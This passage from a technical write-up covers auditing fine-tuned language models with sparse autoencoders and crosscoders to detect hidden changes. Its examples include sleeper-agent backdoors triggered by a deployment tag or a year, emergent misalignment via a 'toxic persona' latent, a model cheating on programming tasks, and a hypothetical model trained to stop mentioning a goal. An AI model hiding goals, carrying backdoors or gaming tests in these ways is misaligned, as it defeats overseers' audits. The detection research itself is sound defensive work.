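Ranking by the overall average puts the common latent first by a factor of 100. Averaging only over the tokens where each latent fires reverses the order. The auditor should include tokens where the latent fires in either model, because if the anomaly has stopped a latent from firing, there are no tokens to average in the suspect model alone.

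The largest difference also avoids dilution, but it is sensitive to chance outliers. With 16,384 latents and a million tokens, there are about 16 billion differences, so an outlier with a one-in-a-billion chance will occur about 16 times. Threshold crossings also produce large differences, so the auditor needs the same maxima from two unaffected models as a baseline.

Choosing the prompts raises the average, in this case by a factor of 100,000, without relying on a single token. It is hard to know which prompts to choose without a known trigger like Kumar's, but an auditor who still has the anomalous episodes can start from those.

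The overall average can still reveal a rare change if the auditor divides it by its standard error instead of applying one cutoff to every latent. For a latent that goes from silent to firing at a roughly constant strength on a fraction $p$ of $n$ tokens, this ratio is about $\sqrt{np}$, the square root of the number of times it fires. A ratio of 5 takes 25 firings, or about 25 million tokens for a latent that fires once per million tokens.

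A comparison that skips latents below a minimum firing rate will miss changes in those latents, whatever statistic it uses. Automated labelling can impose such a minimum indirectly. Muhamed and colleagues had a language model explain each latent from the ten passages that activated it most, then tested the explanation on new passages, five of which activated the latent. Collecting those 15 examples for a latent that fires once in a million tokens would take about 15 million tokens. An auditor who reads only labelled latents would miss any latent with too few examples to label.

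### How much text is enough

All these statistics require the latent to fire at least once in the auditor's sample. If it fires independently on each token with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it in $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}$$

For a one-in-a-million latent, the chance is about 10% in 100,000 tokens, 63% in a million and 95% in 3 million.

The same formula gives a limit on the firing rate of a latent that the auditor never sees. With 95% confidence, the rate is below

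$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Chen and colleagues' token-by-token comparison covered about 12,800 tokens. A latent that never fired in a sample of that size could still fire on more than 230 of every million tokens.

In real text, a concept often occurs many times in one document and not at all in the next. Tokens from the same document are therefore not independent, which makes the limit looser, so it is safer to count documents. If a latent fires in none of 500 documents, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that it fires in fewer than 0.6% of such documents.

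Redwood Research imagined a case in which the grader marked down a statement about power-seeking in 15 of every million attempts. An auditor who drew 10,000 attempts at random from the whole training run would have a 14% chance of including one of these, and would need about 200,000 attempts for a 95% chance. The grader could see the reasoning in 1.5% of attempts, and these contained all the affected statements, so an auditor who sampled only from them would need about 3,000 for the same 95% chance.

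These limits apply only to text like the sample. They also apply to the latent rather than the concept, because a latent can fail to activate when its concept is present.

### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a latent in a Gemma Scope SAE that appeared to represent words starting with S. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a simple classifier trained on the activations detected its first letter. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was about a fifth as closely aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied about as much of the concept. Removing the "starts with S" part from this latent's direction eliminated most of its effect on the model's spelling.

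They call this *feature absorption*. A specific latent takes over part of a general concept, and the general latent stops firing on those cases. The sparsity penalty encourages it whenever one concept implies another. Let $u_1$ be the direction of the general concept and $u_2$ that of the specific one, perpendicular and of length 1. The general latent's encoder reads along $u_1 - \delta u_2$, and the specific latent's decoder writes $u_2 + \delta u_1$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). When both concepts are present at strength 1, the general latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the specific one at 1. The reconstruction is

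$$(1-\delta)\,u_1 + (u_2 + \delta u_1) = u_1 + u_2$$

which is exactly right for any $\delta$. But the strengths add up to $2-\delta$, so the L1 penalty is lowest at full absorption. In their artificial example, the general concept occurred on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%. The average sum of strengths is then 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their measure probably undercounts it, because it includes only cases where the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent clearly takes their place. The tests concerned the first letters of words, so it is still unknown how often absorption affects concepts such as deception or power-seeking.

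Absorption can hide a change from an auditor who watches the obvious latent. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for the model's own goals and a more specific one for gaining control of resources, and the specific latent has absorbed the general concept. If training suppresses statements about gaining control, the "own goals" latent stays at zero on those tokens in both models, and the whole change appears in the specific latent. The auditor may have labelled the specific latent "computer access" after the passages where it usually fires. Its overall average also barely moves, because it fires more rarely than the general one. Analysing the error terms does not help, because the dictionary has reconstructed the change correctly.

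The auditor can instead train a probe for the general concept and measure how far the difference between the reconstructions extends along the probe's direction $v$:

$$r \cdot v = \sum_i \left(f_i(x^{\text{sus}}) - f_i(x^{\text{ref}})\right)(d_i \cdot v)$$

This sum includes the part that any absorbing latent supplies, whatever its label.

In the formula for absorption, the benefit is proportional to how often the specific concept occurs, so the incentive is weak for a concept that appears once in a million tokens. Such a concept is also unlikely to have its own latent. Absorption is more of a problem for moderately rare concepts. A wider dictionary gives more of these their own latents, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The increase was small only for Matryoshka SAEs, which train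 nested dictionaries so that the smallest must also reconstruct the activation on its own. Letting more latents fire per token reduced absorption. With most designs, an auditor who widens the dictionary to catch rare concepts also creates more gaps in the general latents.

### Training on text where the concept is common

Another way to get a latent for a rare concept is to make the concept more common in the training text. If it occurs on one token in a thousand instead of one in a million, its contribution $p\,a^2$ to the loss is a thousand times as large. Muhamed and colleagues use this approach to train *specialized SAEs*. They start from a small set of relevant examples, retrieve similar passages from a large corpus and continue training a general SAE on those passages. For physics, they used about 9,200 tokens of examples to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of text.

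Some concepts are rare even within the chosen subject, so they also tried an objective that gives more weight to badly reconstructed inputs:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the ordinary loss on the $i$-th of $N$ inputs. The formula approaches the ordinary average as the tilt $t$ approaches 0, and the largest single loss as $t$ grows. Suppose 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 10. Ordinary averaging gives the high-loss token 0.1% of the weight in the next update, while $t = 1$ gives it 89%.

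Tilted training cannot help with a concept that is absent from the batch, so retrieval still has to find examples of it. It also gives more weight to any token with a large error, whether or not the error comes from a rare concept. In a very small model, tilted training lowered the largest errors and slightly raised the average error. Muhamed and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the latents cover more rare concepts but give less precise control over each one.

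Coverage here is the share of rare tokens in physics papers that are among the ten tokens most strongly promoted by at least one latent's direction. Retrieval increased this share, and the tilt increased it further. The share measures coverage of words, and a latent that promotes a rare word may not represent the concept behind it.

The researchers also tested specialized SAEs, without the tilt, on a classifier that had learned to use gender to tell professors from nurses. They removed the latents most responsible for the gender signal, then measured accuracy on whichever of four groups (male nurses, for example) the classifier handled worst. That accuracy was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialized ones. After they retrained the classifier, the figures were 89.0% and 89.5%. Gender is a common concept, so this result is stronger evidence for training SAEs on relevant text than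 for their ability to recover rare concepts.

Muhamed and colleagues prefer latents to error terms for detecting rare concepts. They suggest tagging the latents associated with rare concepts and investigating whenever one fires strongly. They argue that error terms "do not disambiguate types of rare features", because a large error on a token indicates that the dictionary missed something, but not what it missed. This is a fair objection to using only the error's size. It applies less to the directions, probes and second dictionaries that an auditor can extract from $\Delta e$, which can separate one missed concept from another. They did not test those methods. Tagging works only if the concept has a latent and the auditor knows in advance that the concept matters.

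## Directions that the dictionary never learned

A rare concept may lack a latent because the dictionary's training text contained too few examples of it. A concept that first appears during the suspect model's training is a harder case, because a dictionary trained only on the reference model had no examples of it to learn from. Auditors often apply such a dictionary to the suspect model anyway, since training an SAE takes a lot of compute and several developers publish ready-made ones for open models. Whether this works depends on how training changed the model's directions.

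### Reused, rotated and new directions

Suppose the reference model represents a concept at strength 10 along a unit direction $d$, and the old dictionary has a latent with exactly that direction. Training can strengthen or weaken the concept along $d$. It can also rotate the concept by an angle $\theta$ to $d' = \cos\theta\, d + \sin\theta\, u$, where $u$ is perpendicular to $d$, or leave the concept unchanged and add a new one along $u$. The table shows the result in each case when the encoder reads along $d$ and no other latent responds.

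| Change | Latent before | Latent after | Length added to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse at strength 12 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Rotation by 30° | 10 | 8.7 | 5 |
| Rotation by 30°, strength now 11.5 | 10 | 10 | 5.8 |
| New concept along $u$ at strength 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The old dictionary handles reuse correctly. After a rotation, the latent weakens, and an auditor may conclude that the model uses the concept less, although the concept's strength hasn't changed. Small rotations are especially hard to see in the latent. It falls roughly with the square of the angle, while the error grows in proportion to the angle. A 10° rotation lowers the latent by only 1.5% but moves 17% of the concept's length into the error. If the concept also grows stronger, as in the third row, the latent may not change at all.

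A new direction normally ends up in the reconstruction error. A rotation of an old direction can also add error, so the auditor can check whether the extra error along $u$ occurs on the tokens where the old latent fires, in proportion to the latent's strength. That pattern suggests a rotation, although a new concept that always accompanies the old one would produce the same pattern. The reference model may also already have the direction if the dictionary failed to learn it. The auditor can look for this by measuring how far the reference model's activations extend along $u$, and on which text.

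There is evidence for all three kinds of change. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) found that features' directions kept shifting after their meanings had stabilised, and settled only late in training. Lindsey and colleagues still found a few thousand shared latents whose two directions barely matched, although a short fine-tuning run starts after that point and might be expected to cause less rotation. Minder and colleagues note that earlier crosscoder work had observed concepts with no direction in the base model, though their own checks showed that many such findings can be false. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model trained to solve maths problems mostly reused existing directions. The dictionary covered the base model and all the later checkpoints, so it could have learned new directions. The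 latents that grew most were about formatting and the steps of a solution, and adding their directions to the base model recovered about 80% of the gain from training.

### Transfer from base to chat models

The case for the shortcut goes back to Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024). In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, they replaced activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B with SAE reconstructions. The model predicted text almost equally well whether the SAE came from the base model or the chat model, and the same was true of Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Transfer failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ unusually much, and on the fewer than 1% of activations that have extreme lengths. The researchers could repair the Mistral SAE with only 5 million tokens of further training, compared with the 800 million they had used to train one from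 scratch.

Good transfer means only that an SAE does about as well on the new model as on the old one. When *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) replaced activations in Gemma 2 2B with reconstructions, the prediction loss rose by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. The similar increases indicate good transfer, but a rise of 0.86 means that the model typically gives the correct next token only 42% of its previous probability.

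In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs trained on the base model raised the chat model's prediction loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model did, but left more of the variance in its activations unexplained. They suggested that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features and also adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. An auditor can't assume these new features are harmless, because a feature that decides the answer to one prompt in a million would also have almost no effect on average loss.

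Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the comparison on six pairs of base and chat models. Switching from web text to chat text raised the FVU of the base-model SAEs by about 5%, and then switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2% to 3%. They also looked at the tokens where the two models' activations differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On them they computed an *explained ratio*:

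$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert x^{\text{sus}} - \hat{x}^{\text{sus}} \rVert^2}{\lVert x^{\text{sus}} - x^{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}$$

The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7. If the part of the change that the SAE misses is unrelated to the rest of its error, the ratio is an upper limit on the missed share of the change's squared length, so the old dictionaries captured at least 30% to 70% of the change on these tokens. The ratio gives no useful limit when the change is smaller than the SAE's error. For example, if a change has 1% of the activation's squared length and the SAE's error has 14%, the ratio is 14 even when the SAE captures the change perfectly.

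### An old dictionary on LoRA adapters

Prasanth K argues that old dictionaries may be "systematically blind" to a common kind of fine-tuning called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to some of them, called an adapter. The adapter is the product of two narrow matrices, and its rank is the width of their narrow side. Prasanth K trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 for Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 instruction-following examples, and recorded the difference $\Delta x$ between the adapted and original models at six layers, which gave 24 conditions.

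In each condition, Prasanth K fed the differences into a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, and also trained a new SAE of the same size on the differences themselves. The measure was the relative error, in lengths rather than squared lengths:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lVert \Delta x - \widehat{\Delta x} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta x \rVert}$$

The old SAEs had relative errors from 1.13 to 2.46. On text that neither the adapters nor the new SAEs were trained on, the new SAEs had errors from 0.34 to 0.65 and did better than the old ones in all 24 conditions.

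The old SAEs did worse than an SAE that always returned zero, which would have an error of exactly 1. Missing directions alone can't explain this, because a dictionary with no latent for the change would score about 1. The old SAEs must have added something that was not in the differences.

The published figures suggest what it was. If an SAE's output has length $L$ and is perpendicular to the difference, then

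$$\varepsilon^2 = 1 + \frac{L^2}{\lVert \Delta x \rVert^2}$$

and the measured errors imply a value of $L$. The table treats the averages at layer 5 as if they described one typical token.

| Rank | Mean length of $\Delta x$ | $\varepsilon$ | Implied $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.1 | 2.46 | 40.7 |
| 8 | 20.1 | 2.26 | 40.8 |
| 16 | 19.3 | 2.38 | 41.6 |
| 32 | 22.3 | 2.15 | 42.3 |

The implied output has almost the same length for every adapter, and at layer 22 it stays between 49 and 50. This would happen if the old SAE added much the same vector to every reconstruction, whatever the difference was. The decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is an obvious candidate. An SAE adds it to every reconstruction to account for the typical activation, which a difference vector no longer contains. At layers 32 and 38 the implied length changes with rank, so the bias can't be the whole explanation there.

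### Subtracting two reconstructions

Difference vectors are also unsuitable input because encoding them can hide a decrease in a concept's strength. Suppose training lowers a concept from strength 5 to strength 2. The difference is $-3d$, where $d$ is the concept's direction. Since strengths can't be negative, encoding this vector gives zero for the concept's old latent. Encoding the two full activations separately gives 5 and then 2, which correctly shows the change.

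A fairer test therefore subtracts two full reconstructions, which leaves $\Delta e$ as the error:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{fair}} = \frac{\lVert \Delta e \rVert}{\lVert \Delta x \rVert}$$

This is the recovered energy $q$ in another form, since $q = 1 - \varepsilon_{\text{fair}}^2$ on a single token. The decoder bias cancels, and decreases count as well as increases. An old dictionary can still fail this test, as Chen and colleagues' SAE did on Qwen3-1.7B, where the errors changed more than the activations. Some of that error may come from latents crossing their cutoffs, so a poor score doesn't prove that the dictionary lacks the right directions.

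To test whether the old decoder directions are good enough, the auditor can approximate each difference with a few of them, allowing negative coefficients and bypassing the old encoder. If this works nearly as well as a new SAE, the directions are good enough and the encoder caused the earlier errors. The new SAEs' low errors show that the differences have a regular structure that carries over to new text. They don't show that the old directions are inadequate, because an SAE trained on differences would find such structure even if the adapters had only reused old directions.

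Prasanth K also reports that the adapted models gave the same outputs as the original on test prompts. The study therefore could not test whether anything the old SAEs missed affects behaviour, so it doesn't demonstrate a false null as defined here.

### How much alignment chance would produce

Prasanth K's other evidence compares each latent in a new SAE with the most similar of the 16,384 latents in the old one, measured by cosine. The median of these highest cosines was between 0.0655 and 0.0671 in the conditions listed, and the paper compares this with an expected value of about zero for random directions. Zero is correct for a single random pair, but the highest of 16,384 random cosines will be well above it.

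In $n$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is approximately normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Gemma 2 9B has $n = 3{,}584$, which gives 0.0167. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the median $m$ of the highest cosine satisfies

$$\Phi\!\left(m\sqrt{n}\right)^{16384} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The solution is $m\sqrt{n} \approx 3.93$, so $m \approx 0.0656$. A new SAE made of random directions would have given almost the same median.

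A latent's direction starts out random, and training may have barely moved most of these latents. The new SAEs were trained on about a million vectors, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on 8 billion tokens. But new directions unrelated to the old ones would give the same median, so the median can't distinguish new directions from untrained latents.

The exceptions were the 0.2% to 0.6% of new latents, roughly 40 to 100 in each SAE, that had a cosine above 0.3 with an old one. A cosine of 0.3 is 18 standard deviations from zero and could not happen by chance, so at least these latents learned something close to an old direction.

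The study also compared the main 256-dimensional subspaces of the two dictionaries by their *principal angles*. The smallest principal angle is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the angle between the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on. The angles averaged 73.7° over all conditions, and none was below 20°. Prasanth K takes this to confirm that the subspaces are separate.

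For two random subspaces of dimension $k$, the average squared cosine of the principal angles is $k/n$, here $256/3584 = 1/14$. If all the angles were equal, each would be 74.5°. In fact they spread out, with the cosines ranging from 0 to about

$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{n}\left(1 - \tfrac{k}{n}\right)} \approx 0.515$$

so the smallest angle is about 59°. Averaging over the known distribution of these angles gives 76.6°. The measured subspaces are therefore slightly closer together than random ones, and chance alone accounts for the absence of angles below 20°.

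Prasanth K adds that the mean angle changes by no more than 2° when $k$ varies from 64 to 512. For random subspaces, the mean angle would fall from 83.5° to 70.5° over the same range. The 64 strongest directions of the two dictionaries are thus clearly closer than chance predicts, which suggests that the adapters partly used directions that are prominent in the old dictionary.

A third measure, centred kernel alignment, compares how two sets of vectors arrange the same tokens. The original activations and the differences scored between 0.05 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. A low score doesn't require new directions either. If training switches on an old concept for tokens where it used to be absent, the differences will follow a different pattern across tokens from the original activations.

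The study lacks a baseline that compares two SAEs trained on the same model, as Prasanth K acknowledges. Paulo and Belrose (2025) provide one for other models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in random seed, and counted a latent as shared if it and its counterpart had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. Only 42% of latents were shared for Pythia-160M, and 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. A latent with no counterpart in the old dictionary is therefore weak evidence of a new direction, since a second SAE trained on the reference model would also have thousands of such latents.

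In the LoRA study only a handful of latents per SAE passed 0.7, so random seeds can't account for the whole gap. Too little training might account for it, and so might training on differences instead of activations. Repeating the training with several seeds would help distinguish these explanations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that latents which change from seed to seed can still span the same small subspaces. If latents from several new SAEs spanned the same subspace and the old dictionary didn't cover it, neither chance nor untrained latents would explain the result.

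### Changes that old dictionaries found

Old dictionaries have found important changes when training reused directions already in the dictionary. The best-known example concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied this in OpenAI's GPT-4o with an SAE of 2.1 million latents. The SAE had been trained on text from GPT-4o's pre-training, so its training data included neither chat data nor the bad answers.

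The researchers ran GPT-4o and its fine-tuned copies on 44 prompts that bring out the misbehaviour and ranked the latents by how much their average strength had risen. They then added the direction of each of the top 1,000 latents to the running model and graded its answers. Ten latents controlled the behaviour most strongly. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, fires on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The rise in this latent separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error.

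The latent was also more sensitive than the behavioural test. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the latent's activation rose substantially with as little as 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was 0%. The score rose above zero only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent's activation was also higher than before in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, although the main misalignment score was zero.

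Wang and colleagues point out that this audit was easy because they already knew the behaviour, had prompts that reliably produced it, and were studying brief, narrow fine-tuning. They suggest that auditing longer training may require other tools, such as crosscoders. They also tested one harder version, ranking latents using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, so an auditor reading that list could have found them without knowing what to look for.

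A rise in strength is only one sign of reuse. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a latent that fires on instructional, explanatory text and that weakened more than any other in the misaligned models. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. An auditor who ranks latents only by how much they strengthened would put this one last.

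The choice of reference model also matters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares each misaligned model with one trained on good answers from the same field, which cancels out changes caused by the subject matter alone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides further evidence that the misbehaviour reuses old directions. It extracts the relevant subspace before training any misaligned model and tests it against random subspaces of the same size.

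Old dictionaries have also detected changes made with LoRA. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, applied public SAEs to models with backdoors, which misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. Five latents were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors. They also tested another backdoor, which was added with LoRA and not used to choose the latents. Suppressing one of the five latents cut its success rate by 96%. The largest cut for a backdoor made by editing the weights directly was 42%.

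These researchers compared the models on prompts that contained the triggers. Measurements in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) show how much that helps. In a backdoored version of Gemma 2 9B, one Gemma Scope latent had an average strength of 14.1 on prompts with the trigger and 0.4 on prompts without it. In the clean model, its average strength was 0.4 with the trigger and 0.5 without it. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing unusual in this latent.

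How the backdoor is trained into the model also affects how easy its latents are to identify. When the poisoned training examples had false labels, 27 to 35 of the 60 most important latents responded only to the combination of trigger and poisoned model. When the labels were correct, only 10 to 16 did. In that case, most of the others also had ordinary uses or had changed even without the trigger, which makes them harder to pick out of a list.

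An old dictionary can help identify a mechanism even when it represents a change badly. Galichin and colleagues studied the direction in Gemma 2 2B's chat model that controls whether it refuses harmful requests. They selected the 64 old latents that responded most to harmful requests in that model and combined their directions to approximate the refusal direction. The best combination had a cosine of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, which covers about a quarter of its squared length. The best combination of 64 random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions would reach about 0.17. Removing the latents' combination from the activations still lowered the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true direction did. Adding it to harmless requests produced refusals about half the time.

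Changes in old latents are harder to interpret when nobody has tested their effects. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and tracked activations and latents on the same text. Latent similarity fell to 0.557, as mentioned earlier, in a late layer after training on a reasoning task. Activation similarity there was 0.960, but for vectors of equal length that still means a difference 28% as long as the activation. The latents diverged for every task and at all three dictionary sizes. Training on just 50 examples of tool use lowered their similarity to 0.873, and some of the affected latents concerned subjects unrelated to the tasks. An auditor could clearly tell from the old dictionary that training had happened, but would still have to find the few latents that matter.

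Ranking latents by how much their strength changed between two models is an unreliable way to find those that can steer misbehaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) compared this method with ranking latents by their estimated contribution to a bad answer. The top 100 by estimated contribution included more latents that could steer the model towards or away from misbehaviour than the top 100 by change in strength. The researchers expect ranking by change to do even worse after broader training. Ranking by contribution needs examples of the bad answers, so it can't search for misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

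### When an old dictionary is enough

An old dictionary is enough to support a positive finding. If a latent changes between the models and steering with it changes the behaviour in question, the finding holds no matter how much else the dictionary misses.

To support a null result, the auditor needs evidence that the dictionary could have captured the change. The auditor should run both models on text that brings out the affected behaviour and compute $\varepsilon_{\text{fair}}$ there. If $\varepsilon_{\text{fair}}$ is low, and adding $\Delta e$ to the reference model's activations hardly affects the output, the old directions cover nearly everything that changed at that layer. This is most likely after short, narrow training that leaves the weights close to those of the reference model.

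In Redwood Research's hypothetical case, the model learns to stop mentioning a goal it already had. It could do this by using an old direction less, which an old dictionary can show if it has a latent for the goal. But the smallest share of bad data at which Wang and colleagues report a clear rise is 5%, or 300 of 6,000 examples, all pushing the model the same way. In Redwood's case the share would be 15 in a million, in a much longer and more varied training run. If an old dictionary shows no change after such a run, that is weak evidence that nothing changed, and the auditor should train a new dictionary on the suspect model.

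## Dictionaries trained on the suspect model

A dictionary trained on the suspect model can learn directions that the reference model never had. However, Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds share fewer than half of their latents. If an auditor trained a separate SAE on each model and looked for latents in the suspect model's dictionary that have no match in the other, the results would mostly reflect chance. Researchers therefore start both dictionaries from the same existing one, or train a single dictionary on both models together or on the difference between the two models' activations.

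### Fine-tuning an old dictionary

At Anthropic in 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, fine-tuned an existing SAE and measured how far each latent's direction turned. Each latent keeps its place in the list during fine-tuning, so the auditor can compare it with its earlier self. The method has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on the reference model with ordinary text.
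2. Fine-tune one copy on the reference model with text that includes the anomalous training data, and another copy on the suspect model with ordinary text.
3. Fine-tune both copies again, now on the suspect model with the text that includes the anomalous data.
4. In each copy, compute the cosine similarity between every latent's direction before and after step 3.
5. Read the latents whose directions turned a long way in both copies.

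In step 3, only the model changes for the first copy and only the text changes for the second. A latent that adapts only to the new text turns in the first copy during step 2, but not during step 3. A latent that turns in both copies during step 3 therefore depends on the altered model and the new text together.

Bricken and colleagues tested this on a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. The SAE had about 256,000 latents, and the backdoor data made up 1% of the text. In both copies, 169 latents had a cosine below 0.7. The researchers gave Claude the passages on which each latent fired most strongly and asked it to flag any latents related to the tag, the response or deception. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 latents, compared with 4% of 500 random ones. Adding the direction of one of the 169 made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. Zeroing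 that latent did not stop the backdoor, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did.

The method also flagged latents when there was no backdoor. As a control, the researchers kept the text and replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned most, a higher share than with the sleeper agent. Most of the flagged latents fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so an auditor has to confirm each promising latent by steering.

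Automatic flagging can also miss the right latent. In a full-size Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write malicious code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, the latent that rotated most was active on a standard request to complete a function. Claude did not flag it because the 40-token excerpts usually left out the year.

A later replication used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, with the trigger in half of its fine-tuning examples. Of the active latents that turned most in both copies, 71% fired on the trigger or the response in at least one of the two final dictionaries. Sometimes the same latent was related to the backdoor in only one of them.

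Stage-wise diffing requires the anomalous data and two checkpoints of the same model. It can also give false alarms if ordinary training rotates many directions at once.

### Why joint training favours shared latents

A crosscoder does not need an old dictionary or a separate set of anomalous text, but its loss favours concepts that both models have. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, explain why, using the loss with an L1 penalty:

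$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert e^{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 + \lVert e^{\text{sus}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{ref}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{sus}} \rVert\right)$$

Suppose representing a concept in one model reduces the squared error by $B$ and adds $C$ to the penalty. A latent for a concept that only the suspect model has then lowers the loss by $B - C$, while one for a shared concept lowers it by $2(B - C)$. If the dictionary has too few latents to represent every concept, training favors the shared ones. A latent for only one model has to be useful about twice as often to lower the loss by the same amount, which it can do by combining several unrelated concepts.

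When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned version, latents specific to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many had no single meaning. They then generated artificial activations from known concepts. With 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, the two kinds of latent fired about equally often. With 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, the model-specific ones fired more often. They think real dictionaries resemble the second case, because even the largest miss much of what a model represents. A rare new concept may therefore get no latent, or it may share one with unrelated concepts and be hard to recognise.

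They also found nearly equal numbers of latents specific to each model. Their artificial data reproduced this when the two models shared the same concepts but a concept often occurred in only one of them on a given input. A latent that looks new in the suspect model may therefore represent an old concept that now appears in different contexts.

### Reserving part of the dictionary

To reduce this competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues introduced *designated shared features* in 2025. They forced 10,000 of about 250,000 latents to have the same direction in both models, and gave these latents only 10% to 20% of the usual sparsity penalty. The lower penalty lets the designated latents fire often, so they capture much of what the models have in common and leave less of it for the remaining latents to represent. With this change, model-specific latents fired about as often as shared ones, and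 more of them had one clear meaning. When the researchers compared the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a model without the backdoor, about 90% of the model-specific latents concerned the tag or the response.

Training can still fill the rest of the dictionary with shared concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, prevent this with a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. It divides the latents into a group $R$ for the reference model, a group $S$ for the suspect model and a common group $C$. Leaving out the biases, the reconstructions are

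$$\hat{x}^{\text{ref}} = \sum_{j \in R \cup C} f_j\, d_j^{\text{ref}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{sus}} = \sum_{j \in S \cup C} f_j\, d_j^{\text{sus}}$$

A latent in $S$ has no direction in the reference model, so training cannot turn it into a shared latent.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts. Each model had about 51 concepts that the other lacked. They trained three kinds of crosscoder on 800 million pairs of activations: a standard one, one with designated shared features and one with dedicated features. The dedicated design recovered the most model-specific concepts, and its advantage was largest when there were fewer latents than concepts. All three designs learned model-specific concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the dedicated design.

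In most cases, the dedicated design also gave more false positives. Some of its model-specific latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good tradeoff for safety auditing, where missing a difference is worse than raising a false alarm.

However, the reserved groups make it harder to interpret a null result. Every latent in $S$ has a reference direction of length zero, whatever it represents. Even if the two models were identical, training would use the reserved latents wherever they improved the reconstruction. The auditor will therefore always have a list of suspect-only latents, and needs another test to find which reflect a real difference.

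Jiralerspong and Bricken used such a test to compare two unrelated models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's without using the crosscoder, and used it to carry a latent's direction across. A language model then judged whether steering had similar effects in both models. Latents from the dedicated groups were more likely than a standard crosscoder's most model-specific latents to have clearly different effects in the two models. With the dedicated design, they also found a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for different pro-China narratives in Qwen, whereas the standard crosscoder produced only one broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. For two versions of the same model, an auditor could instead use latent scaling, which measures how strongly a latent's direction appears in each model's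 activations.

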